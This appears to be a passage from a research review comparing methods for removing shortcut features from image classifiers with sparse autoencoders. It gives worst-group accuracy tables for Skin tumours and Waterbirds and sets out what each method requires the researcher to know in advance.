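| Worst-group accuracy | Original | Muting, 25 labels per group | New last layer, 25 | Muting, 200 | New last layer, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tumours, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
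| Skin tumours, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

Muting did best with ResNet-50 and very few labels. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, it did worse than training a new last layer at every number of labels, and retraining on balanced groups reached 72.1% with 200 labels per group. Perhaps AlexNet's SAE doesn't separate bird from background well, but the experiment has no independent record of either direction to confirm this.

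The method also worked with labelled images from only one class, such as a single type of bird on both backgrounds. That makes sense, because the type of bird can't influence the correlation if it never changes. In the plotted ResNet-50 results on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed about level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the entries. They take this as a sign that the SAE separates shortcut and intended features cleanly, but it could also mean that the classifier needs only a few entries.

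### What each method needs to know

The methods differ most in how much the researcher has to know before starting:

| Method | Required knowledge | Test with known features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint subspace estimation | Labels for the shortcut and the intended feature | Synthetic activations with perpendicular directions |
| CARE | Labels for the intended feature and the group | Known directions added to GPT-2 activations |
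| Regression on input patterns | Exact definition of the candidate feature | Networks trained on easy and hard features |
| Whitening before an SAE | None | Two-dimensional simulation |
| Matching pursuit SAE | None | Synthetic concept trees |
| Reweighted SAE | None | Synthetic sparse features |
| Specialised SAE | Examples from the subject area | None; judged by classifier accuracy and other scores |
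| SHIFT | Ability to recognise the shortcut in SAE entries | None; judged by classifier accuracy |
| Muting by correlation | Labels for the shortcut on a few dozen images | None; judged by classifier accuracy |

The first three methods have the most relevant tests, but they can only confirm or refine a feature that someone has already thought of. The methods that need no labels could in principle reveal an unexpected feature, but their tests didn't include a strong shortcut that usually occurred with a weaker intended feature. SHIFT and muting don't require finding the intended feature, but they do depend on the network having learned it. An improvement in accuracy shows that the network learned the feature, but not where the feature is.
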